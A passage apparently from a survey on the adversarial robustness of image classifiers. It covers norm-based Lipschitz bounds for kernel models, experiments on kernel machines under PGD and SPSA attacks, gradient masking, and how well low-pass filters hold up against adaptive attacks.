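3. If every input has similarity 1 to itself, expanding the square gives ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = 2 − 2k(x, x′).

The limit this places on an attacker depends on how quickly similarity falls with the distance r between the inputs. For the Gaussian kernel, k = exp(−r²/(2σ²)), where σ is the length scale. Since 1 − e^(−u) is never more than u, the squared distance in step 3 is at most r²/σ², so the model's Lipschitz constant is at most ‖f‖/σ.

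The Laplacian kernel, k = exp(−r/σ), has a sharp peak at r = 0. The same calculation gives only

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(2r/σ).

This bound does not limit the slope, because a square root rises infinitely steeply at zero. With σ = 1 and a step of 0.01, it allows the output to change by up to 0.14‖f‖, compared with 0.01‖f‖ for the Gaussian kernel. No better bound follows from the norm alone, because for any two inputs some function of norm 1 changes by exactly ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ between them. A Laplacian model with finitely many training points has a finite Lipschitz constant, but a small norm does not guarantee a small constant. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) examines which kernels guarantee which kind of continuity.

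Both bounds guarantee a radius around an input within which the prediction cannot change. For a two-class model that predicts the sign of f, with f(x) = 1, ‖f‖ = 10 and σ = 1, this radius is 0.1 with a Gaussian kernel but only about 0.005 with a Laplacian kernel.

### Why the bound does not rank kernels

A longer length scale σ makes the factor 1/σ smaller, but σ also affects how large a norm the model needs to fit its training data. The table shows this for a Gaussian kernel and training points spaced 1 apart on a line. In each case, f is the smallest-norm function that fits the labels exactly.

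| Length scale σ | ‖f‖ for labels +1, −1 | Slope bound ‖f‖/σ | ‖f‖ for labels +1, −1, +1 | Slope bound ‖f‖/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 14.1 | 1.73 | 17.3 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.73 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 2.00 | 284 | 28.4 |

With two points, the longest length scale gives the smallest bound, about 2, which is the lowest possible value for a function that has to change by 2 over a distance of 1. With three points, the function also has to reverse direction, which requires a very large norm when the length scale is long, so the best length scale is 1. A designer who knows σ but not ‖f‖ therefore cannot tell which model has the better guarantee.

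The bound also gets looser as the training set grows. If n training points are far apart compared with σ, a model that fits labels of +1 and −1 consists of n separate bumps and has a norm of about √n. With 10,000 images, the guaranteed radius at a training image is about σ/100, although the nearest change of prediction is several σ away. The gap arises because the norm includes every bump, while an attack on one image usually involves only one or two of them.

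### Bounding the norm of a network

Bietti and colleagues apply the same inequality to convolutional networks, using a kernel whose map Φ never increases distances. The norm ‖f‖ is then itself an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant, and it lies between two quantities that training can influence:

largest slope anywhere ≤ ‖f‖ ≤ ω(‖W₁‖, …, ‖W_L‖).

Here ‖W₁‖ to ‖W_L‖ are the spectral norms of the layers, and ω is a function that increases with each of them.

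The norm of f is the largest value of ⟨f, u⟩ over all u of length at most 1, so searching a smaller set of u gives a lower bound. Most such u do not correspond to any change in an image. Restricting u to differences Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x), with δ of length at most 1, gives the largest change in output that a perturbation can cause. Penalising this change resembles adversarial training. Letting the two inputs approach each other gives a gradient penalty instead. In practice, training can search only the current batch of images, which lowers the bound further. Reducing a lower bound does not force the norm down as reducing the upper bound does.

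The upper bound was less useful in experiments, however. Bietti and colleagues trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each method at a range of strengths and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD under ℓ2 budgets. Controlling the spectral norms alone did not produce robust networks, though it helped when combined with adversarial training. This is possibly because they measured the norm of each layer's filter matrix. A 3 × 3 convolution applies that matrix to overlapping patches, so it can stretch an image by up to three times that norm. Over eight such layers, the excess could reach a factor of 6,561. The orthogonal layers of the previous section avoid this problem by constraining the whole convolution.

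As the budget for adversarial training grew, the two bounds moved in opposite directions. The networks became less sensitive to perturbations of the training images, but the product of their spectral norms rose. Bietti and colleagues suggest that separating a ball around every training image takes a more complex function than separating the images themselves. Such a network may be stable only near the data, but this was still enough to protect many test images. Gradient penalties on the network's output reduced both bounds.

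They also prove a bound on the error rate for new images under attack. For a two-class model with labels of ±1 and an ℓ2 budget ε, this rate is at most the share of training images with a margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖, plus a term of order ‖f‖/(γ√n), for any γ > 0. If ‖f‖ is 10, ε is 0.05 and γ is 0.5, the first part counts every training image with a margin below 1.5. A small norm helps with both parts, but only if the margins do not shrink with it.

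### Measured robustness of kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of ordinary kernel models in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, comparing these models with fully connected and convolutional networks. They trained the kernel models with squared error (ridge regression), the logistic loss, and the hinge loss of support vector machines (SVMs). They mostly used small greyscale images from FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They chose each model's settings by its accuracy on clean validation images.

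Their main attacks were 100-step PGD and AutoAttack's automatic-step version of PGD, both using the cross-entropy loss. The table shows accuracy under PGD with ℓ∞ budgets. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network and WideResNet-28-10 a much larger one, and neither had adversarial training.

| Model | FashionMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 | KMNIST, clean | 8/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
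| Laplacian ridge regression | 90.26% | 66.33% | 30.35% | 92.62% | 86.67% | 69.53% |
| Laplacian logistic regression | 88.18% | 73.03% | 48.19% | 92.26% | 85.08% | 62.61% |
| Gaussian SVM | 89.62% | 50.67% | 8.29% | 93.14% | 82.99% | 49.51% |
| LeNet-5 | 90.54% | 26.88% | 0.18% | 95.49% | 87.34% | 57.57% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 93.57% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 98.61% | 94.99% | 30.65% |

On FashionMNIST, the kernel models lost accuracy far more slowly than the networks. On KMNIST, the WideResNet was the most accurate model in the table at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the least accurate at 20/255.

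Some kernel models also outperformed adversarially trained networks. On KMNIST, with an attack budget of 40/255, Gaussian logistic regression kept 73.4% accuracy, compared with 28.0% for LeNet and 20.1% for a fully connected network, both adversarially trained. Yadav and colleagues had trained those networks for a budget of only 16/255, so the comparison favours the kernel model. They also searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each of 423 KMNIST images. For the median image, it was nearly twice as large for logistic regression as for the adversarially trained networks.

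The advantage was smaller on colour photographs. Yadav and colleagues used only five two-class problems from CIFAR-10, such as deer against truck. Kernel models beat fully connected networks on four of the five, by up to 4 points. LeNet did about as well as the kernel models against ℓ2 attacks and better against ℓ∞ attacks. These results are weak evidence of how kernel models would do on the ten-class task used in the rest of the literature.

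Kernel models that learn which features matter were more accurate but often less robust. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel model, finds the directions in which its output changes most, and stretches those directions before fitting again. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this raised a Gaussian model's clean accuracy from 62.56% to 82.46% but lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 34.44% to 21.29%. Stretching the directions to which the model is already sensitive makes its output change even more when the input moves slightly along them.

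#### Less smoothness, more measured robustness

Yadav and colleagues tested kernels from the Matérn family, with the Laplacian and Gaussian kernels at the two ends of their range. The parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are. Surprisingly, with other settings fixed, robust accuracy fell as ν rose on KMNIST, QMNIST and SVHN, with no clear pattern on FashionMNIST. Shorter length scales also generally made Laplacian models more robust, but somewhat reduced their clean accuracy. For Gaussian models, the effect of length scale varied with the dataset.

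Strengthening the ridge penalty, which directly reduces ‖f‖, had little effect until the penalty was large. A large penalty improved robustness to larger perturbations on three of the four datasets but reduced clean accuracy. If these measurements are right, the least smooth kernels resist attack best, even though the norm-based guarantee is weakest for them. However, all of these comparisons used only PGD, and an older experiment shows how PGD can produce the same pattern.

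### How a short length scale stops an attack

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, trained Gaussian SVMs on MNIST digits and attacked them with 30 gradient steps. For models that separate threes from fours, the attack made the model classify 100% of threes as fours at a length scale of 7.1, 53.4% at 3.2, 14.8% at 2 and 5.3% at 1. All four models were at least 99.5% accurate on clean digits. For models with all ten digits, the attack succeeded about 92% of the time at a length scale of 3.2 and 24% at 1.

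They then attacked the ten-digit models with length scale 1 using a different objective, and the success rate rose to 100%. The average total change to an image was about 18, or 0.023 per pixel, almost the same as in the first method's successful attacks. The short length scale had stopped the first method, but changes of about the same size could still cause errors.

A model with two training points shows how this happens. Let f(x) = k(x, x₁) − k(x, x₂), where k is Gaussian and the points are 1 apart. By symmetry, the boundary is halfway between them, 0.5 from x₁, whatever the length scale. The size of the slope at x₁, however, is

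(1/σ²) · exp(−1/(2σ²)),

which is 0.61 for σ = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for σ = 0.1. Shortening the length scale has made the function almost perfectly flat at x₁ without making the prediction there any harder to change.

An attack that uses only the gradient's sign could follow even this tiny slope if it started exactly at x₁, but from a slightly different starting point the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the image is 0.05 from x₁ on the side away from x₂. With σ = 1, reducing f means moving towards x₂ and across the boundary. With σ = 0.1, x₂ has negligible influence there, so f falls fastest in the direction away from x₁ and therefore away from the boundary. The attack ends up on a plateau where f is close to zero but still positive.

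A Laplacian kernel misleads an attacker who starts on this side at any length scale. Beyond x₁, f is a positive constant multiplied by exp(−s/σ), where s is the distance from x₁. The attacker can keep lowering f by moving away from x₁ without ever reaching an error. The effect may be less extreme for real images, which have many neighbours in many directions, but it could explain why rougher kernels looked more robust under PGD.

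Han and Rubinstein's successful attack reduces the ratio of the top score to the runner-up's score instead of reducing the top score. In the two-point example, the scores are k(x, x₁) and k(x, x₂), and the logarithm of their ratio is a linear function of x. Its gradient always points from x₂ to x₁, so moving against it leads straight to the boundary. The gradient has length 1/σ², so a shorter length scale makes it larger. The method works less well when the runner-up's score is negative. This happened on USPS, another set of digits, where the method succeeded on 71.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary attack.

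### Do the 2026 checks rule this out?

Yadav and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. It randomly moves every pixel up or down by a tiny amount, measures the change in the loss, and averages over several trials. SPSA was weaker than PGD on every kernel machine they tested, so they concluded that the gradients were not masked.

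That check cannot detect the failure in the two-point example. SPSA changed each pixel by at most 0.001, or a distance of 0.028 for a 28 × 28 image. It therefore estimates the same local slope that PGD computes exactly, and on a plateau or behind a training point that slope misleads both attacks. The estimate is also poor, because SPSA used 16 random trials per step (32 for logistic regression), and in 784 dimensions an estimate from 16 trials has a cosine of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. On KMNIST at 32/255, SPSA left Laplacian ridge regression with 72.79% accuracy and PGD left it with 35.47%, so SPSA could easily miss serious masking.

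The length scales are another reason for doubt. Yadav and colleagues considered length scales of 0.5 to 4 for logistic regression and used 2 for their adversarially trained ten-class models. If these kernels work on pixel values between 0 and 1, a length scale of 2 is short enough that Han and Rubinstein's gradient attack failed on more than 85% of threes and fours.

PGD reduced the Laplacian SVM on FashionMNIST to 0.27% accuracy at 55/255, which is evidence against a complete stall because it shows that the attack can find errors when the budget is large. Laplacian logistic regression, however, fell only from 33.83% at 32/255 to 26.00% at 55/255. The Gaussian logistic model's 73.4% on KMNIST also stands out, because ridge regression with the same type of kernel kept only 12.5%. There is the strongest case for retesting these two logistic results with a stronger attack.

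Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because kernel models should have smooth loss surfaces. But the two-point Gaussian function is infinitely differentiable and still sends the attack the wrong way. Four kinds of attack would test this explanation properly:

- **The score-ratio attack.** It has already broken Gaussian SVMs with short length scales, and it suits any model whose leading scores are positive.
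- **Gradients from a smoother copy.** An attacker can train the same kind of model on the same data with a longer length scale and use its gradients. In the two-point example, the copy has the same boundary and leads the attacker straight to it.
- **A search from the other side of the boundary.** The boundary-following attack that Tramèr and colleagues used against an ensemble defence starts from a misclassified image, so it needs no useful gradient at the original.
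- **The rest of AutoAttack.** The evaluation used only its cross-entropy attack. Square Attack makes large changes within the budget and could cross a plateau that SPSA's tiny trials cannot.

Until someone runs such attacks, the kernel results are best read as upper limits on robustness. The kernel models may well keep at least part of their advantage over ordinary networks on FashionMNIST, but their advantage over adversarially trained networks is much less certain, since adversarial training has held up under years of stronger attacks.

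#### Random features and a clear case of masking

SPSA did expose masking in random-feature models. In these models, the random, untrained layer consists of many waves across the input space, which together approximate a kernel and make the model faster to use on large datasets. The table shows two such models with 50,000 features.

| Model | Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
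| Gaussian features, FashionMNIST | 8/255 | 42.91% | 49.19% |
| Laplacian features, KMNIST | 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% |
| Laplacian features, KMNIST | 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% |

The Laplacian model's robustness under PGD is almost entirely an illusion. Approximating a Laplacian kernel requires drawing the waves' frequencies from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. Among 50,000 features, the highest frequency is typically tens of thousands of times the median. Waves with very high frequencies add little to the output but dominate the gradient, because a wave's slope grows with its frequency. PGD follows these ripples, while SPSA's finite steps skip over the finest of them. SPSA can therefore detect gradient masking by fine ripples, though it misses masking by broad plateaus.

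For Gaussian features, Yadav and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose steadily with the number of features, and SPSA gave no sign of masking. In a theoretical analysis by Hassani and Javanmard, by contrast, too many random features reduced robustness. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the analysis is too pessimistic because of its assumptions about the features. The difference could also come from the range of sizes tested, since Yadav and colleagues used 10,000 to 60,000 features, while the theory describes a limit in which the number of features, the input dimension and the number of examples all grow together.

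### Training kernels against attacks on the input

Adversarial training is harder for kernel models than for networks. In ordinary kernel training, the best function is always a weighted sum of kernels centred on the training points, but this no longer holds when the loss depends on the worst point within a region around each image.

Yadav and colleagues restore a finite form by assuming that the budget ε is small. To first order, the worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty, as for networks. For a two-class model with the logistic loss and an ℓ∞ attacker, they minimise

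Σᵢ [ loss(f(xᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ ] + (λ/2)‖f‖².

The exact expansion would multiply the gradient of f by the slope of the loss, which is at most 1. Replacing that slope with 1 makes the problem convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. But training then penalises the gradient fully even at images the model already classifies confidently.

The best function now has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ [ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + βᵢ · ∇k(x, xᵢ) ],

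where the gradient of k is taken with respect to the training point. The new terms let training tilt the function at each image as well as raise or lower it. They also add one coefficient per pixel. For ten classes and 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the full model has 471 million coefficients. A restricted version, in which all classes share one tilt direction at each image, has 48 million but loses convexity. The method needs kernels that are twice differentiable, which excludes the Laplacian.

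Training the restricted model took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression and 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet. On KMNIST, its accuracy was 88.40% on clean images, 86.27% under PGD at 8/255 and 82.40% at 20/255. Its accuracy at 20/255 is well above that of every model in the earlier table. But the penalty flattens the function at the training images, and the two-point example shows that this need not move the boundary any farther from them. SPSA was again the only check besides gradient-based attacks, so these figures need the same stronger tests.

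### Training against attacks in feature space

Instead of changing the image, a hypothetical attacker could change its representation Φ(x) directly. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let this attacker add any vector d of length at most δ to Φ(x). Since f is linear in Φ(x), the attacker can shift the output by up to δ‖f‖ in either direction. For a regression target y and squared error, the worst-case loss is therefore exactly

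(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

No search is necessary, and the average of this loss over the training data is convex in f. It is also an upper limit on the loss under any attack on the input that moves Φ(x) by at most δ. With a Gaussian kernel, this covers perturbations of length up to

σ · √(2 log(2/(2 − δ²))),

or about σδ when δ is small. With the kernel exp(−r/σ), it covers only σ log(2/(2 − δ²)). For δ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the two lengths are 0.1 and 0.005, the same as in the earlier certificate example. Ribeiro and colleagues print both limits with δ in place of δ², which makes the protected regions too large when δ is below 1.

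#### The difference from ridge regression

Ridge regression minimises the average of (y − f(x))² plus λ‖f‖². Expanding the worst-case loss gives the same two kinds of term and a third one:

(y − f(x))² + 2δ‖f‖ · |y − f(x)| + δ²‖f‖².

The middle term ties the penalty on the norm to the size of the errors. Ribeiro and colleagues solve the problem by repeating a weighted ridge regression, whose effective λ at the solution is δ² + δē/‖f‖, where ē is the average absolute error. If δ is 0.1 and ‖f‖ is 10, an average error of 0.1 gives a λ of 0.011, and an average error of 1 gives 0.02. Noisier data therefore lead to stronger smoothing without any tuning. A training point with error e gets a weight of 1 + δ‖f‖/|e|, so points that the model already fits closely count for more.

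The best λ for ridge regression depends on the noise level, which is usually unknown. Let s be the noise level and R the norm of the true function. With n training points, the new method's error bound is of order sR/√n when δ is proportional to 1/√n. Ridge regression achieves this bound only if λ matches the ratio s/R. Otherwise, its bound is of order (s² + R²)/√n, which is about ten times larger when s = 0.1 and R = 1.

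For robustness, δ should stay fixed as the dataset grows, because the attacker's budget does not shrink. The table shows R² on Abalone, a standard regression dataset. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.1 | ℓ∞ budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, tuned λ | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature space, δ proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
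| Feature space, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature space, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input space, ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training in feature space improved robustness to attacks on the input, and a small δ did so with almost no loss of clean accuracy. A larger δ protected better against the ℓ∞ attack but reduced clean accuracy by a third. Part of this loss occurs because the attacker assumed in training can reach representations that no real input produces.

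Ribeiro and colleagues report that their feature-space adversarial training beats adversarial training on the inputs. That comparison is weak, because the input-trained model did hardly better than ridge regression even under the kind of attack it was trained to resist. They suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise, which would mean that training on the inputs did not reach a good solution.

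Unlike a gradient penalty, the feature-space method penalises ‖f‖, which limits how sharply f can change everywhere. A plateau in f is therefore less likely to make the model look more robust than it is. But the evidence so far covers only regression, and Ribeiro and colleagues leave classification to future work.

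## Low-pass filtering of images and features

A low-pass filter keeps the slow variation across an image and removes fine detail. As a defence, it is applied before classification, on the assumption that a perturbation too faint to notice must be mostly fine detail. Simple filters take little computation and work with any classifier. Unlike a Lipschitz constraint, a filter does not limit the classifier's own slope, so its protection depends on how much of the perturbation it removes.

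### What a blur can guarantee

A perturbation δ reaches the classifier behind a linear blur B as Bδ. If the classifier has Lipschitz constant L, the scores change by at most

L‖Bδ‖₂ ≤ L‖B‖ · ‖δ‖₂,

where ‖B‖ is the spectral norm of the blur, the largest factor by which it can stretch a perturbation. An ordinary blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using weights that add up to 1. If the attacker brightens every pixel by 0.01, every blurred pixel is also brighter by 0.01. ‖B‖ is therefore at least 1, and the guaranteed radius is no larger than it would be without the blur. The same holds for ℓ∞, because the uniform brightening uses the attacker's full budget and passes through undiminished.

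Many other patterns pass through the blur almost as easily. Suppose the blur gives a pixel half the weight and its left and right neighbours a quarter each. If the attacker adds vertical stripes that repeat every T pixels, the blur multiplies their contrast by (1 + cos(2π/T))/2.

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast after the blur |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 50% |
| 8 pixels | 85% |
| 16 pixels | 96% |
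| 32 pixels | 99% |

Weights that add up to less than 1 would lower the bound, but they would also darken the image and shrink the differences between images by the same factor. The classifier would then have smaller margins for the same L.

### How much a filter can gain

A filter can still help if it removes patterns the classifier is sensitive to. Suppose the filter keeps a share q of all spatial frequencies. The attacker can then use only the part of the classifier's gradient that lies in those frequencies. If the gradient is spread evenly over all frequencies, that part has √q times the original length, so a successful perturbation has to be 1/√q times as long. The same square-root factor applies to an attacker confined to a random subspace.

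Keeping a quarter of the frequencies therefore gains a factor of 2. Gaining a factor of 10 would require deleting 99% of them, which would leave a CIFAR-10 image with about a 3 × 3 block of its 32 × 32 frequencies. The gain is larger than 1/√q if the classifier relies mainly on the deleted frequencies, and smaller if it relies mainly on those kept.

Retraining tends to push a network towards the second case. A network trained on sharp images often does badly on filtered ones, so designers usually retrain it behind the filter, where it can use only the remaining frequencies. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained a CIFAR-10 network behind a filter that kept a 15 × 15 block of frequencies, or 22% of them. Its clean accuracy was 92.35%, compared with 96.26% for an ordinary network, so the filtered images still contained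 most of the information needed for the task.

The retrained network was more accurate on blurred test images (89.29% against 72.73%) but less accurate on images with fog (81.91% against 89.97%) or reduced contrast (69.17% against 82.25%). Fog and contrast changes consist mainly of low frequencies. They are not attacks, but the results suggest that the network had become more sensitive to low frequencies, which an attacker can still use.

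### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Yin and colleagues also measured the frequencies in PGD perturbations for CIFAR-10. Perturbations for an ordinary network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so these perturbations look high-frequency by comparison. When the network was adversarially trained, the perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies, much like photographs.

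A perturbation shows only the errors that one attack found, so Yin and colleagues tested the networks' sensitivity directly. They added one wave pattern at a time to the images, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the very lowest frequencies. Yin and colleagues concluded that an attacker who searches low frequencies should easily find errors, and that JPEG compression and similar filters should not be expected to stop such an attacker.

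The frequencies to which a network is most sensitive also depend on the dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, compared the success of PGD attacks restricted to different frequencies. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked better against an ordinary network, while low-frequency attacks worked better against an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and the smaller TinyImageNet, the output was most sensitive to low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training.

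In a separate experiment, Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images that had lost 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. They argue that early successes with blurring and JPEG compression, mostly on CIFAR-10, led researchers to generalise from an unusual dataset. The frequency restriction in their ℓ∞ attacks was not exact, because taking the gradient's sign turns some low-frequency patterns into high-frequency ones.

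*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that the network's bias towards certain frequencies matters alongside the dataset, and finds that CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations. A wavelet analysis, *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024), finds that most of the perturbation lies in the upper part of the low-frequency range. The wavelets could not fully separate the perturbation from the image, so there was no band containing only the perturbation that a filter could remove.

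Results on newer models also differ. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and finds that successful perturbations depend on middle and high frequencies, while attacks restricted to low frequencies are inefficient. But in *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), a low-frequency version of PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded against vision-language models on 79% of 400 examples. An inefficient attack can still succeed if the budget is large enough, which may explain part of the difference.

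#### Attackers can choose smooth perturbations

All these measurements depend on how the attacker builds the perturbation. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the attacker's norm constraint from ℓ1 to ℓ2 on four datasets and nine network designs. For each norm, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. They then smoothed each perturbation by different amounts and measured how much it changed, since smoothing changes a smooth perturbation little.

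Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. The measurements do not extend to ℓ∞, the norm usually used to bound attacks when testing filters. They were also rescaled separately for each network and dataset, so they show how smoothness varies with the norm but not whether a given filter would remove the perturbation.

An attacker can also deliberately make perturbations smooth. Duhme and colleagues cite a 2020 method, *Smooth adversarial examples*, that builds a smoothing step into the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches for perturbations through the decoder of an image-generating model, which tends to produce broad, structured changes. Its perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency, where a blur removes almost nothing, and they transfer well between different network designs.

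The most direct test of filters against such attacks is *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019). The targets were the four best defences from a 2017 ImageNet competition. Each defence processed the image before passing it to adversarially trained networks:

- a trained denoiser;
- random resizing and padding;
- random shifts, shears, zooms and rotations;
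- median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

Sharma and colleagues put each preprocessor in front of the same adversarially trained network. They built their perturbations using the network without the preprocessors, and restricted them to the lowest n × n frequencies of a 299 × 299 image. With n = 128, this is 18% of the frequencies.

The low-frequency perturbations fooled the defended networks far more often than unrestricted ones did. They fooled the network as often with the winning defence, the denoiser, as without it. Perturbations restricted to the same number of high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies did worse, so the advantage came from the low frequencies and not merely from searching a smaller space.

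Unrestricted attacks were stronger than low-frequency ones against ordinary networks, and the results did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. The low-frequency perturbations were also visible at the competition's budget of 16/255. Sharma and colleagues therefore doubt that ℓ∞ measures visibility well, but the perturbations were within the budget the defences were built to withstand.

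### Median filters under an adaptive attack

A median filter is not linear, so the bound for a blur does not apply to it. It removes isolated bright or dark pixels and keeps edges sharper than a blur would. Xu and colleagues combined it with reduced colour depth in a 2017 defence called feature squeezing. Squeezing the input stopped 84% to 100% of perturbations made by an attacker who did not know about the defence.

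He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test with an attacker who accounted for the median filter. They included the filter in the model under attack and searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed its classification. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset and used those that the model classified correctly.

| Images and filter | Attack success | Average ℓ2 perturbation |
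|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no filter | 100% | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 2 × 2 median | 100% | 1.57 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 100% | 1.29 |
| MNIST, 5 × 5 median | 100% | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, no filter | – | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 100% | 0.205 |

The 3 × 3 filter, which had given Xu and colleagues their best accuracy on MNIST, did not make attacks any harder. The 5 × 5 filter made them much easier, probably because digits consist of thin strokes. A straight stroke three pixels wide fills 15 of the 25 pixels in a window centred on it, so the median filter keeps it. If the attacker narrows the stroke to two pixels, it fills only 10 and the filter removes it.

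The sample is small but sufficient for the conclusion, because the attack succeeded on every image and any weakness in the attack could only have made the filter look better than it was. He and colleagues also attacked the full defence, which flags an image if the classifier's outputs for the original and squeezed versions differ too much, and found it not much stronger than colour-depth reduction alone.

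### Filters inside the network

Some designers have moved the filter from the image to the network's feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer produces. Blurring these maps has the same limitation as blurring the image, since slow variation still passes at full strength. But training can adjust the layer before the filter, and a designer can replace the fixed blur with a penalty that encourages smooth features.

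#### BlurNet

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) is a low-pass filtering defence against stickers on road signs. The attacker may change only the pixels under the stickers, but may change them a lot. The stickers produced sharp local spikes in the first layer's feature maps. The most successful version adds the total variation of these maps to the training loss. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values, so the penalty discourages spikes.

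The tests used 40 photographs of stop signs. For each defence, the attack tried to make the network classify them as each of the 17 other signs, and the table gives the highest of the 17 success rates. The adapted attack on the blur layer was limited to low frequencies, and the adapted attacks on the other two defences included the penalty used in training.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
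|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 90% | – |
| 5 × 5 blur of features | 86.3% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Penalty on high frequencies in features | 84.5% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total-variation penalty | 85.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 20% | – |

Raju and Lipasti conclude that total variation is the only truly robust version, because adapting the attack raised its success rate by just 2.5 percentage points. That difference is one image out of 40, and the adapted attack is also a doubtful test of this defence. The penalty affects only training, so the ordinary attack already had exact gradients for the finished network. The adapted attack added the penalty to its objective, so it also tried to keep the features smooth, which is not necessary to fool the network.

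This second goal seems to have weakened the attack, since the perturbations averaged 22% of the image's ℓ2 norm under the ordinary attack but only 4% under the adapted one. The 20% figure is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, not the upper limit that Raju and Lipasti describe. They also report that ordinary PGD, with ten steps at 8/255 and access to every pixel, breaks all their defences.

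#### Smoother filters and larger first layers

Lukasik and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the network's weights, using filter-frequency regularisation to penalise high frequencies in the convolution kernels. *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) changes only the first layer. Its Adversarial Noise Filter enlarges that layer's kernels from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, increases their number to 256, and then applies max pooling, which takes the largest value in each 5 × 5 window. Neither method uses adversarial examples during training. The table shows results for ResNet20, a small CIFAR-10 network, at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255.

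| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.26% | 12.41% |
| Filter-frequency regularisation | 90.54% | 29.14% |
| Adversarial Noise Filter | 83.09% | 55.14% |
| One-step adversarial training | 70.31% | 36.47% |

These networks are deterministic, so AutoAttack is a reasonable test, and both methods appear to improve robustness. But the perturbation budget is an eighth of the usual one. The adversarially trained network is also a weak comparison, because training on one-step attacks at 8/255 greatly reduced its clean accuracy. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, a network trained with a gradient penalty kept 81.53% accuracy at 2/255, twice the budget used here, though the network and attacks were different.

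Five of the seven networks with the new first layer also showed a standard warning sign of gradient masking, with slightly higher accuracy under many-step PGD than under the one-step attack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 to 7 points.

Suresh and colleagues attribute the robustness to the removal of noise. They tested the three changes separately under PGD. Larger kernels raised accuracy from 27.22% to 45.54%, max pooling raised it to 45.37%, and more kernels raised it to 29.91%. All three together gave 59.93%. None of these changes limits the slope. For example, max pooling with overlapping 5 × 5 windows can copy a change in one pixel to 25 positions, which multiplies the change's ℓ2 length by 5.

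On ImageNet, the new layer gave no robustness by itself, so Suresh and colleagues combined it with one-step adversarial training. This combination reached 52.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.05% for the same network with its original first layer. The original network's accuracy was 42.36% under the one-step attack, so it had probably undergone catastrophic overfitting during training. The new layer may have helped mainly by preventing this.

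When adversarial training works properly, smoothing the features seems to add little. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), a Gaussian blur of the feature maps left accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 53.9% with the blur and 54.3% without it. The blur was intended to make explanations of the network's decisions steadier, and the network adds the blurred features to the original ones, so fine detail still reaches the later layers.

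### Noise followed by a bilateral filter

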